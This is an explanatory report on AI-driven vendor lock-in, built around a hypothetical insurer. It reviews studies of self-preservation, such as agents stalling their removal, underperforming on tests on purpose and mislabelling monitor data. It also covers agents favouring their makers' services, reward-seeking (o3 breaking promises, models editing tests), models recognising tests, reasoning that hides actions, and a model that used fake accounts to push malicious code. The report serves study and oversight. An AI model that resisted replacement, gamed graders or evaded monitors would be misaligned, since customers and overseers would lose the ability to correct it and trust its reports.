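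When the prompt described the rival's kit as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched to it, while Claude, running inside Claude Code, stayed with Anthropic's in 88% of runs. Under the same conditions, the same Claude model chose Anthropic's kit in 16% of runs when reached through the API without Claude Code. The pattern was similar when the agent had to appoint a model to judge matters such as contract disputes. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude appointed itself in 92% of runs inside Claude Code and in 7% through the API.

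The stubbornness therefore came largely from the harness. Claude Code includes a file of guidance for working with Anthropic's API, and in at least one run the model cited that file as a reason to choose Anthropic. The file describes when to use the guidance and contains no instruction to prefer Anthropic. Anthropic may have meant only to help people who had already chosen its products. The comparison removed the whole harness, so it can't show how much of the effect came from this file. But the preference mostly disappeared when the model was run through the API, and an aim that belonged to the model should have survived that change.

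Favouring a company's products also didn't extend to grading code, where the same agents gave no meaningful advantage to work labelled as their own company's. But Betley and colleagues did find such an advantage when agents graded written answers. Claude Code scored answers higher when they were labelled as coming from Claude Opus 3 rather than GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

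*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared the same two agents on a wider range of tools. Two of the tools belonged to the agents' makers. Anthropic had bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, and OpenAI had bought Statsig, which lets a company switch features on for some of its users.

| Tool and owner | Claude Code's main recommendation | Codex's main recommendation |
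|---|---|---|
| Bun (Anthropic) | 63% (19 of 30) | 13% (4 of 30) |
| Statsig (OpenAI) | 0% (0 of 75) | 27% (20 of 75) |

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gaps, since Claude mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers without ever making it the first choice, and Codex mentioned Bun in 73%. But the agents also differed greatly on tools for which Ong lists no ownership link. Codex recommended Cloudflare's Workers service in 49% of answers and Claude in 9%, while Claude recommended the messaging service Twilio in 59% and Codex in 25%. Because the agents differ this much even on tools with no listed ownership link, the two gaps that match ownership are suggestive at best. Ong says the data can't show a motive or mechanism. The study comes from Amplifying, which addresses part of its advice to tool vendors and may benefit if they worry about what agents recommend.

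What Ong's comparison lacks is a group of models whose makers have nothing to sell in the category. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, supply one. They gave models 20 kinds of programming task, such as storing files or translating text, for which several cloud companies offer comparable services. Ten of the models came from developers with a stake in one of those companies' services. Three others, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls. The measure of bias is a subtraction:

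bias = share of the model's choices that go to its maker's services − share of the controls' choices that go to the same services

If Google's services are just popular or well documented, the controls should choose them too, so the subtraction removes that effect. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, the difference was 18.8 percentage points when it wrote single pieces of code and 39.2 points when it worked as an agent and built a ten-file program. For Amazon's Nova Pro, it rose from 12.2 to 30.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a negative result to a bias of 16.3 points. Six of the ten models showed a clear bias on single pieces of code, and all seven tested as agents favoured their maker's services.

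The first choice of supplier also tended to carry over to later files. The last four files in each program did unrelated jobs, so a program that used Google to pass messages could have used any company's service to translate text. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had chosen Google in the first file, it chose Google about 90% of the time in those later files. Some of this is because using one supplier keeps a program simple. But four of the five models that the researchers could compare with the controls stuck with their maker's services more often than the controls did in the same situation, by 30 to 47 percentage points.

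This is the strongest evidence here that AI-written software can add to vendor lock-in. The researchers, who had public funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation, say it shows neither intent nor a mechanism, and they didn't measure what it would cost to move the programs later. Choosing its developer's services also does little to keep a model in use. If Gemini builds the insurer's claims software around Google's storage, the insurer may keep paying Google for years after it has replaced Gemini. An agent that writes calls to its own developer's models has a better chance of keeping its model family in use, though the developer can still retire the version that wrote the code.

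### When the agent itself would bear the cost

Many models clearly favour the name their instructions give them, and often their maker's products. But an aim would have to persist when circumstances change, and in these experiments a new name could reverse the preference and a different harness could remove most of it. To find out whether an agent aims to stay in use, researchers need to compare what it does when its own removal is at stake with what it does when something else is.

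*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to a repeat of the role-reversal test on late-2026 models, takes this approach. It tested 15 models in episodes where a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own fault or give up access to a system. An episode counted as self-preservation if the agent hesitated, objected, stalled or interfered, whatever its reason. This happened in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those the outcome the person needed did not happen. The rate was 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates and Claude Haiku 5.5 one of the highest, at 61%. But Haiku's resistance was mostly delay, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many customers would prefer.

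The most useful results come from pairs of scenarios in which the agent faces the same decision but the consequences differ.

| Agent's task | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Label deceptive transcripts to train a monitor | The monitor will watch this agent: 21% | It will watch another agent or an employee: 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score means replacement and deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
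| Choose which services survive a cost cut | The cut would remove this agent: 51% | The cut would remove an ordinary tool: 64% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |

The percentages show how often agents mislabelled transcripts, failed the test on purpose, protected a service that should have been cut, or kept the memory. In the first two pairs, agents misbehaved more when the result would affect them. This is evidence of something like self-interest, and it comes from actions rather than word associations. In the cost cut, however, agents broke the rules for an ordinary tool at least as often as for themselves, and the difference could be chance. An insurer that saw only its own system's name on the protected list would naturally suspect self-preservation, but the system might have protected any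 useful service.

When the threat was reduced from permanent deletion to restricted operation, the share of episodes in which resistance blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Resistance that agents justified by their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while resistance that they justified by the task stayed at 12%. This looks like means-end planning in some models. Claude Haiku 5.5's blocking rate fell by 39 percentage points under the smaller threat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which resisted most often, hardly changed when the researchers reduced this or any of seven other pressures. Gemini therefore showed the least sign of weighing consequences, which suggests a learned tendency more than a plan.

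These scenarios still gave the agent a job and a threat, and one small model played every human and said nothing more after handing over the decision. They can't show whether an agent would pursue its own survival across unrelated tasks over months of work. The clinic's notes also show that a good reason for delay can easily look like self-preservation. Telling the person about the notes would have been enough, but many agents kept or copied the memory instead. If the insurer had already saved its system's notes elsewhere and the system still refused to delete its memory, concern for the notes would not explain the refusal.

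## How to judge what is behind a given case

If the insurer's claims system refuses to delete its memory even after the insurer has saved the notes elsewhere, the system may be aiming to stay in use, but there are other possible explanations. The vendor may have told it to keep its memory, or training may have taught it that users get upset when they lose things. To narrow the list, the insurer can choose one circumstance to change, predict what the system would do under each explanation, then make the change and see which predictions fail.

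Good behaviour needs the same scrutiny, because a system can give right answers for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia-detection program that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Its answers looked correct on X-rays like those in its training data.

### What each cause predicts

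The table covers conduct that favours keeping the present system, such as inflating the cost of switching. Under vendor strategy, the vendor deliberately arranged this conduct, whereas under undirected dependence any such conduct is an honest mistake. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a vendor gives a model before any user writes to it.

| What changes | Vendor strategy | Engagement training | Own aim of staying in use | Undirected dependence |
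|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement comes from the same vendor | Resistance ends, since the vendor keeps the customer | Resistance depends on whether users like the present model | Resistance continues, unless the system treats the successor as itself | The move is as hard as any other of its size |
| The vendor itself wants the model retired | The system helps with the move | The system sides with whichever user it is talking to | Resistance continues or grows | The system helps, but staff struggle |
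| Someone tells the model it has another maker | Bias stays with the real vendor's products | Flattery and reassurance continue | Resistance to removal continues | No change |
| The developer removes engagement rewards from training | Little change if the vendor's instructions are the cause | The behaviour weakens or never appears | Resistance continues if the aim came from other training | No change |
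| The model believes nobody will check | No change | Little change, or less effort to please | Resistance grows | No change |
| The customer runs the model without the vendor's system prompt | Resistance ends if the prompt was the cause | Resistance continues, perhaps more weakly | Resistance continues | No change |

A replacement from the same vendor is probably the most useful case for a customer, because vendors often release successors. An objection to the replacement may still be sound advice, so the insurer should ask for the same comparison from both sides, as Migliarini and colleagues did.

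When a retirement that the vendor wants meets resistance, vendor strategy is an unlikely cause, but engagement training is still a possible one, as in the GPT-4o case. An evaluator can test a brand preference by telling the model, in one sentence, that a different company made it. If the preference shifts to that company, as GPT-4o's did, this is evidence against both vendor strategy and an aim of the model's own.

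The prediction about checking is the least certain. In one experiment, promising a review sometimes increased scheming. Also, a model trained to get high scores from whoever evaluates it may behave better under review even if it has no tendency to keep itself in use.

The insurer can make three of the six changes itself. It can compare replacements, change what it tells the system, and announce or withhold a review. It can drop the system prompt only if the vendor also sells access to the model without it. Only the developer can retrain the model without engagement rewards, and the vendor decides when a real retirement happens.

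### Putting numbers on a suspicion

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how far a clue should change the insurer's mind. It multiplies the probability of each cause beforehand by the chance of seeing the clue if that cause were at work. Each product is then divided by the total for all the causes:

P(cause | clue) = P(cause) × P(clue | cause) / Σ [P(cause) × P(clue | cause)]

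The numbers in this example are invented. The insurer starts with probabilities of 0.30 for vendor strategy, 0.30 for engagement training, 0.02 for an aim of the AI's own and 0.38 for undirected dependence. For simplicity, it treats these as rival explanations.

The vendor then offers a newer model, and the claims system argues against it. A vendor would rarely arrange this, so the insurer sets its probability at 0.05 under vendor strategy. A system trained to please might defend a familiar product (0.20), and an honest one might find a real problem with the upgrade (0.10). A system trying to stay would object more often than not (0.60). For an own aim, the product is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012. The four products add up to 0.125, so the probability of an own aim rises to 0.012/0.125, or about 10%.

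Next, the insurer announces that a consultant will check every figure, and the system's bias disappears. The table shows the effect of both clues.

| Cause | Starting probability | Chance of arguing against the successor | Probability after that | Chance that the bias disappears under review | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor strategy | 30% | 5% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Engagement training | 30% | 20% | 48% | 10% | 39% |
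| Own aim | 2% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 39% |
| Undirected dependence | 38% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 12% |

The system would be about five times as likely to argue against its successor if it had an aim of its own than if the behavior had one of the other causes. That is a strong clue, but the other causes together were 49 times as likely to begin with. To make the chances even, a single observation would have to be 49 times as likely if the system had its own aim, and few things a business could observe are such strong evidence.

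After both clues, the software is as likely to have an aim of its own as to be acting from engagement training. The odds of its having its own aim, relative to engagement training, started at 1 to 15. The argument against the successor tripled those odds, and the effect of the review multiplied them by five. The insurer should take seriously the 39% chance that its software has its own aim, but it would still be wrong to announce that the software was trying to survive.

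The answer also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the insurer had started with a 0.2% probability that the AI had an aim of its own, and kept the other causes in proportion, it would have ended at about 6%. If it had started at 10%, it would have ended at about 78%. Two advisers could therefore agree about every observation and still disagree about the cause. Nobody has measured how common such aims are in business software.

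### When two clues are really one

The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the two clues as if the clues were independent once the cause is known. The insurer needs the probability that the bias disappears under review *in a system that has already argued against its successor*, which may be quite different from the probability for systems in general.

Among systems shaped by engagement training, for example, those that defend themselves most strongly may also be the most responsive to whoever is judging them. If the chance that their bias disappears under review is 0.40 instead of 0.10, the probability that the system has an aim of its own is 18%, and the probability of engagement training rises to 72%. In an extreme case, one dramatic sentence in the instructions might produce both kinds of behaviour whatever the cause. The review would then provide no further evidence, and the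 probability of an aim of its own would stay at about 10%.

Dependence can also push the result the other way. A system that plans well enough to resist its successor may nearly always hide this from reviewers. If a system with its own aim has a 0.90 chance of hiding this, instead of 0.50, the final probability that the system has its own aim is 53%.

The insurer therefore learns more from a different kind of test than from repeating the same one. A manager could tell the system that she has decided on the upgrade and is looking forward to it. Suppose the insurer judges the chance that the system then drops its objections to be 0.80 if the cause is engagement training, 0.30 if it is an aim of the system's own, and 0.50 under each of the other two causes. If the system does drop them, the probability of an aim of its own falls from its value in the last column of the table to about 22%, and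 that of engagement training rises to about 58%.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Engagement training and an aim of the model's own are hard to tell apart, partly because a model that seeks a good score behaves well whenever good behaviour scores well. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to distinguish between two related explanations. They studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs, and in training it is usually automated. A reward-seeking model may ignore what its users or developers want if it believes the grader rewards something else.

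One method is to change the model's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes too. Researchers have another model write thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, then train the model under study on them. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. A second copy of the model trains on documents in which these preferences are swapped. The documents describe only the preferences and never show an AI acting on them, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

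The parties' preferences have to conflict for a test to show whose preferences a model is following. When the researchers taught a model about only one party's wishes, it tended to assume that the others agreed. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an invented European law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must endorse the law. If the grader and users want opposite styles, a model that moves towards the grader's style can't be doing so to please users.

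If *R* is the share of answers that use a given style, the measurement is:

gap = *R*(grader wants it, users want the opposite) − *R*(users want it, grader wants the opposite)

A positive gap means that the model leans towards the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), because a habit that appears 98% of the time has little room to rise in percentage points. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

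The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. Their responses to conflicts between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to every belief.

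The researchers then taught early and late versions of the model that the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but breaking that promise was the way to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
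|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mostly when it believed that honesty would score well. Training that openly rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded two models for passing coding tests without checking how they did it, and both learned to edit the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

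For the insurer, the experiments make it more plausible that training a system for ratings could lead it to pursue them against everyone's wishes, including its developer's. They don't show that a released model does this, since developers add safety training before release. They also can't show why a model pursues the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that it may seek approval for its own sake or to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. A large gap would therefore be consistent with both engagement training and an aim of the system's own.

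Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several related motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. The insurer's calculation has the same problem. It divides all the probability among four causes, so it would never reveal a fifth.

### A proposed test of vendor against model

Højmark and colleagues say their method could also measure other dispositions. For example, it could test a model in cases where a vendor's interest conflicts with the model's continuation. The design that follows is a proposal, and they did not run it.

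Researchers would train two copies of a model on invented business documents. Copy A would learn that its vendor earns more when customers move to the next model, but that the present model stays in service only if enough customers keep it. Copy B would learn the reverse. Its vendor earns more when customers stay, but the present model will remain in service only if enough customers move, because the vendor plans to reuse it inside the new product. Both copies would then advise the insurer on the same upgrade, with identical test scores and costs. If *R* is the share of cases in which a copy recommends staying:

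continuation gap = *R*(copy A) − *R*(copy B)

If copy A recommended staying in 70% of cases and copy B in 40%, the 30-point gap would suggest that the model favoured its own continuation over its vendor's revenue. A negative gap would suggest the opposite. A gap near zero would be ambiguous, because the model might favour neither, or might not have learned the documents' contents.

The design should include users' approval as a third interest, since it is the most likely alternative explanation. The researchers would then have to train six copies, two for each of the three pairs of interests. They should also run a version in which an ordinary program's survival is at stake, because agents in earlier tests protected a useful tool at least as readily as they protected themselves.

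The hardest part would be working out what a model treats as its own continuation. One set of documents could say that the vendor will delete the weights but keep the name, and another that it will keep the weights under a new name, so that researchers could compare the results. The researchers would also have to avoid anything that reads like a story about a threatened AI, which might prompt the model to act out that role. Since the training changes each copy, a copy might not treat the original model's future as its own.

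Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Their models sometimes failed to use an implanted belief, especially in more complex tasks, even though they could state it when asked. If a first continuation test found nothing, that would therefore not be reassuring. A customer also couldn't run the test on a closed model without the vendor's help.

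### When the system recognises the test

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it would at work. Højmark and colleagues used training instead of stating the grader's wishes in a prompt, partly because capable models recognize such prompts as tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Another model chose the users, reasoning that graders would reward that choice, so it was seeking reward while appearing loyal to users.

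Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from runs in which the model never mentioned being tested, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

Specialists who have studied the same models can still disagree about what causes a model's behaviour. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. An insurer whose system improves during an announced review faces the same question with much less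 evidence.

### Reasoning that hides the cause

A model's written reasoning can help settle such questions, but it leaves things out. In one set of tests, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions had no matching explanation. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although the model had written nothing about grading in those episodes.

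A model's written reasoning becomes even less trustworthy if training rewards the model for how that reasoning reads. The model could learn to stop writing down a suspicious thought while still acting on it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi lists the exposure of written reasoning to "grading pressure" among the problems Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

Training can spoil a behavioural test in a similar way. If a developer penalises a model each time it argues against its successor, the model may lose the goal of staying in use, or it may learn where such arguments are penalised. Højmark and colleagues explain that more varied training may not help, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score as well as a model that shares its developer's intentions. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard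 to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the published tests.

Customers are the least able to address these problems because they lack the training records and, with closed models, the weights. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke misconduct. An insurer could imitate parts of this by running its own tests and logging the advice it receives, but it still would not know whether the system had been trained on its test questions or very similar ones.

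### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Outside reviewers see more than customers do, and a recent case shows how much that helps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout their behaviour that the company did not know about. Anthropic based its four supporting arguments on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, its training of the current models, and its test results. It rated each argument as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

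As in the insurer's calculation, four moderate arguments make a strong case only if they don't share a weakness. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the reassuring test results would count for less, and so might the part of the experience with earlier models that also came from tests.

In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"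 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That reason should not reassure the insurer much. Slanting an estimate of switching costs takes far less ability than causing a catastrophe, so limited capability could make a catastrophe unlikely while leaving a slanted estimate possible. An earlier review, from March, has a similar gap. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of use had passed without a major incident. But nobody would report an inflated estimate as a major incident, and the customer might never discover it.

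Jurkovic and colleagues called the October review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

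METR has since gained much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over what they published about risk, but it could still redact confidential information. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

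## Which remedies for vendor lock-in would work on an AI system

The insurer may have to act long before anyone can explain why its claims system argues against being replaced. Most of the remedies available to it come from markets such as cloud computing, where the supplier is a firm and customers find it hard to switch because of fees, data formats or contracts. These remedies work better on some causes of dependence than on others, and in a few ways they could help an AI system that aimed to stay in place.

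### Data portability and switching charges

The European Union's Data Act sets detailed rules for leaving a supplier of "data processing services", a term that covers rented servers, platforms for building software and some online software. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* warns that some online software services may not qualify, so the insurer should check before signing whether its claims system does.

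A covered vendor must let a customer start moving after at most two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days. If the vendor can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, the move may take up to seven months. During the move, the vendor must help the customer and keep the service running. Afterwards it must keep the data available for at least 30 more days and then erase it.

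From January 12, 2027, the vendor may not charge for the switching process. Until then it may recover only its direct costs. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, notes that customers will still pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs. The law also allows proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and the ban on charges doesn't cover a service that a vendor built mostly for one customer.

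These rules act on vendor strategy by removing fees and contract terms that a vendor could use to hold a customer. They would probably cut only the data transfer part of the insurer's switching cost. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, call the removal of data transfer fees in the cloud market "benignly unproductive". They want lawmakers to tackle the large providers' product bundles instead.

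The right to take data to a new vendor has limits that matter more for AI than for storage. It covers the data a customer puts in and gets out, including metadata, but not the vendor's trade secrets or other protected assets. The insurer's claims and the system's decisions on them should qualify, while the model's weights almost certainly don't. It is less clear whether the system's notes on staff corrections qualify. They come from the insurer's use of the product, but the vendor could argue that they reveal how the product works.

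The law also requires less of a software vendor than of a firm that rents out servers. The server firm must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. The software vendor must provide open interfaces and, where no common standard exists, export the data in a common machine-readable format. The rules don't require anyone to make the rival system sort claims as well as the old one.

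Portability does little about engagement training, since the model keeps flattering users for as long as they use it. Nor does portability restore the skills staff have lost, although old records can help them relearn the work.

If the system has an aim of its own, portability can help or harm. It helps if the vendor exports the records straight from its database, because the system then cannot leave anything out. But the export may include notes the system wrote, which could influence its successor. The transition period also keeps the old system at work for a month or more after the insurer announces that it is leaving. The insurer could reduce both risks by keeping the notes from the new system until someone has read them, and by limiting what the old system can change during its last weeks.

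### Competition action

Less than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year, according to the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each held 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

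By comparison, nearly half the companies in VentureBeat's survey had replaced an AI model within a year, though some may only have moved to their vendor's next model. Changing models may therefore be far easier than changing the cloud they run on.

The CMA looked for features of the market that harm competition, and did not have to prove that anyone intended to trap customers. The obstacles it found included fees, incompatible interfaces and staff skills that don't transfer between clouds. Vendors need not have planned the skills problem, so a competition authority can examine some unplanned dependence as well as vendor strategy. It could in principle count an AI system's behaviour as an obstacle without deciding what caused it. But its remedies bind firms, and an order to lower a fee or open an interface doesn't change the model's behaviour.

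Such action is also slow. In July 2025, the CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) records that the CMA's board accepted voluntary steps instead in March 2026. Both firms agreed to drop data transfer fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to connect their data centres directly to those of rivals.

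*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the firms had dropped the fees and begun connecting their data centres to Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. It plans another update in spring 2027, by which time AI developers will probably have released several more generations of models.

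A separate case is closer to the insurer's problem. The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and wants to check early on whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft says its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling.

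If companies use Copilot mainly because Microsoft bundles it with Office, giving rivals equal access would address the cause. If employees keep an assistant because it praises their work or talks them out of trying others, equal access would help only indirectly, by making it easier to try something else.

AWS and Microsoft now offer AI tools that help customers move, and the CMA expects coding agents to reduce the work of switching "at least to a degree". But a customer that uses Microsoft's tool to leave Microsoft is relying on its old vendor's system to plan the move. Coding agents have favoured their makers' services in several experiments, so another vendor's agent or an engineer should check the plan.

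### Exit clauses

A contract can go further than the law. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* includes standard clauses for cloud contracts, which customers can adopt or adapt. Standard clauses help most against lock-in that a vendor creates deliberately, because they set the terms for leaving while the vendor is still competing for the sale.

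An AI model is not a party to the contract. A clause can affect it only by obliging the vendor to do something to it, or by allowing the customer to. For a system like the insurer's, a few extra clauses would be worth negotiating:

- The insurer may cut the system's permissions to read-only as soon as it gives notice, without losing the service.
- The vendor delivers the system's own notes as a separate file that people can read.
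- The vendor discloses any standing instruction about competitors, renewals or cancellation.
- The vendor gives notice before it changes or retires the model.

Read-only access would limit a system with an aim of its own, although the system could still try to persuade people. The disclosure clause would expose a vendor that had told its model to discourage customers from leaving, but not a model that had learned to do so from users' ratings, because there would be no instruction to disclose. No clause can restore a skill that staff have lost, so the insurer would need to have them process a batch of claims by hand from time to time.

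### Buying from several suppliers

Keeping a second supplier strengthens the insurer's bargaining position but costs more than leaving the first one entirely. Even after January 2027, the Data Act lets cloud vendors pass on the cost of moving data between services that a customer uses in parallel. The CMA found that large customers often use several clouds but spend most of their money with one.

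The protection depends on how different the suppliers are. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies AI supply chains, in which one firm's product contains models, data and tools from others. It lists homogenisation, the spread of the same components through many products, as a source of harm.

Suppose each of two systems has a 20% chance of slanting an estimate of switching costs. If these chances are independent, both estimates will be slanted only 4% of the time. When only one is slanted, the two figures will usually disagree, which is a useful warning. If the systems come from vendors reselling the same model, the chance that both estimates are slanted could be close to 20%, and the figures will probably agree. For models from different developers, the chance may be somewhere between 4% and 20%, since they can share tendencies.

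Buying from two vendors therefore works best against lock-in caused by vendor strategy, because neither vendor can raise its price without risking business. It works against lock-in caused by engagement training or by the system's own aims only as far as the models differ. It does not prevent the loss of skills, because staff forget how to handle claims whether they hand them to one AI system or two. Each system may also favor itself when comparing the two, so the insurer should not let either one write the comparison.

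### The vendor can fix the model, but may not look

All these remedies help customers leave, but they don't repair the model for anyone who stays. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between recourse, which stops a harm, and repair, which corrects it. The insurer has recourse because it can stop using the claims system, and a reseller has recourse because it can stop selling it. Only the developer of a closed model can retrain its weights. The developer can do this for every customer at once, or withdraw the model altogether.

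A developer is more likely to look for a problem that costs it money. If a model resists the developer's own upgrade, it delays a sale and keeps an old system running, so someone at the company will probably investigate. But a model that resists replacement by a rival's product raises the developer's revenue. This can go unnoticed even if nobody at the company is cynical, because customers can't see the fault to report it and those who stay appear satisfied.

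Customers could supply the missing pressure by testing the model themselves, but lock-in weakens this too. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, show how with a mathematical model of one vendor and one customer. The vendor first decides how open to make its system to inspection and how much effort to put into reducing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring produces evidence, which is worth paying for only if the customer can use it to leave or to obtain compensation. If *δ* is the share of its exposure to harm that a customer could recover with good evidence and *s* is the switching cost, the share it can recover in practice is:

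*δ*/(1 + *s*)

At a switching cost of 1, half of the original share is left, and at 9, a tenth. The customer then monitors less, regulators get less evidence, and the vendor expects fewer penalties and makes less effort. The vendor still meets the visible requirements for making a sale, such as documentation, but does no more than that. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 − *e*, where *e* is the vendor's effort:

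*e* = *H* + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6

*H* is the pressure from evidence that the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring produce. Δ is the pressure from independent audits.

The model leaves out any revenue that a vendor earns from the harmful behaviour. If the vendor's expected revenue rises by *r* times the chance of harm, its effort falls to *H* + Δ − *r*. The last column of the table includes this revenue, with *r* = 0.1.

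| Setting | Monitoring in the original example | Chance of harm | Chance of harm if the behaviour also earns revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly switching (*s* = 9), no independent audit | 0.03 | 37% | 46% |
| Cheaper switching (*s* = 1), no independent audit | 0.10 | 27% | 34% |
| Cheaper switching, strong independent audit (Δ = 1) | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Making switching easier cuts the harm by about a quarter in either case. An independent audit can remove it completely, even when switching is hard, because it doesn't rely on the customer. This takes an audit pressure of about 0.42 in the original example and 0.52 once the behaviour earns revenue, so an auditor has to be stricter about faults that help keep customers.

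Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, so the numbers don't measure the size of the effect in real markets. But the direction of the effect seems right for the insurer, because if it can't afford to leave, it has little reason to pay for tests whose results it couldn't act on.

### Two removals in 2026

A government can also force a vendor to remove a model for everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1.

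Customers lost both models for 19 days. It is unclear how much this harmed them. A customer that needed more than a month to adapt its application to another model, as many in VentureBeat's survey did, could not have finished switching before its original model came back. It might have done better to wait or use an older model. A second supplier would have helped mainly customers already running the same application on that supplier's model. An exit clause would have helped little, since it governs how a customer leaves and can't block a government order.

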